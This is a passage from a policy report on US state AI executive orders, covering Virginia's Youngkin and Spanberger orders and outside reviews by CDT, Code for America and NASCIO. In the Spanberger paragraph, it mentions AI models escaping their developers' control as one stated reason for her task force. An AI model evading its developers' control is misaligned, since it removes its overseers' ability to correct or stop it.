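Youngkin's recommendations were due on 15 December 2023. The following month he signed Executive Order 30, which put standards for state agencies' use of AI into effect and issued guidelines for schools. This was a step forward from his 2023 directive, which had mostly asked for advice. No published evidence was available for this report on whether agencies followed the standards or whether the standards prevented any harm. Government Technology was still covering the subject in October 2024, when it reported on the governor's AI task force.

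Spanberger's task force has a different purpose. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026) calls it a "rapid-response" group and assigns a new AI Policy Planning Unit to support it. Her reasons for creating it include job losses, the use of children's and health data without permission, attempts to build biological weapons with AI, and models that escaped their developers' control. She argues that states have to act because the federal government has refused to.

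The new group does not count as follow-through on Youngkin's directive, and it is too early to judge the group itself. Teale reported the order on 23 September 2026, and even the first data center toolkit, which Spanberger wanted within 120 days, isn't due until January 2027.

### Checks from outside the states

The states wrote most of the accounts of their own success, so comparisons by outside groups are useful, though they measure different things. In 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, compared the AI orders of 13 states and Washington, D.C. StateScoop's *Analysis of state AI orders reveals care, inconsistency* reported the findings in an interview with Madeliene Dwyer, who did the comparison. Dwyer found that governors generally recognized AI's risks and preferred to start with pilots, but that most states had their own definition of AI. Only Maryland,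 Oregon and Washington named civil rights as a priority.

Judging by the text of the orders, Dwyer cited California's and Pennsylvania's as models, California's partly because it required an inventory of AI uses. An official who copied that requirement would still not know how well it had worked, since California's public lists don't include the results. Dwyer's most important recommendation was that agencies manage risks properly, for example by monitoring AI systems before and after they go into use. Pennsylvania's biweekly surveys did some of this monitoring, but they covered employees' experience, not the effects on residents.

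Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their digital services, found in its *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) that states were moving quickly to set up governance and pilots but more slowly to measure results. Government Technology reported this clearly in *Nearly All States Have Piloted AI but Value Is Unclear* (2026), including the finding that only seven states had an established way to determine the public value of their AI projects. The article is the most skeptical of the magazine's follow-up stories, and the skepticism came from the outside report. The assessment named Pennsylvania among the leading states, but not California, Oklahoma or Virginia.

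A survey of state AI officials suggests why measurement lags. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reported the results, which NASCIO published on 17 November 2026 after surveying 33 states and territories. Of the respondents, 97% said their state had an AI policy or guidance, and 83% had a process for reviewing agencies' proposed uses. But 56% had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% named understaffing as one of their biggest problems. Only 44% could set statewide AI policy on their own, another 16% shared that power, and just over half could enforce such policy.

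The survey also found that most of these posts came from a directive by the state's chief information officer, not a governor's order or a law. AI officials have an interest in asking for more money and authority, and NASCIO represents the offices many of them work in. Whether an office has its own budget or can enforce a policy is a factual question, though the officials' complaints about staffing may be partly opinion.
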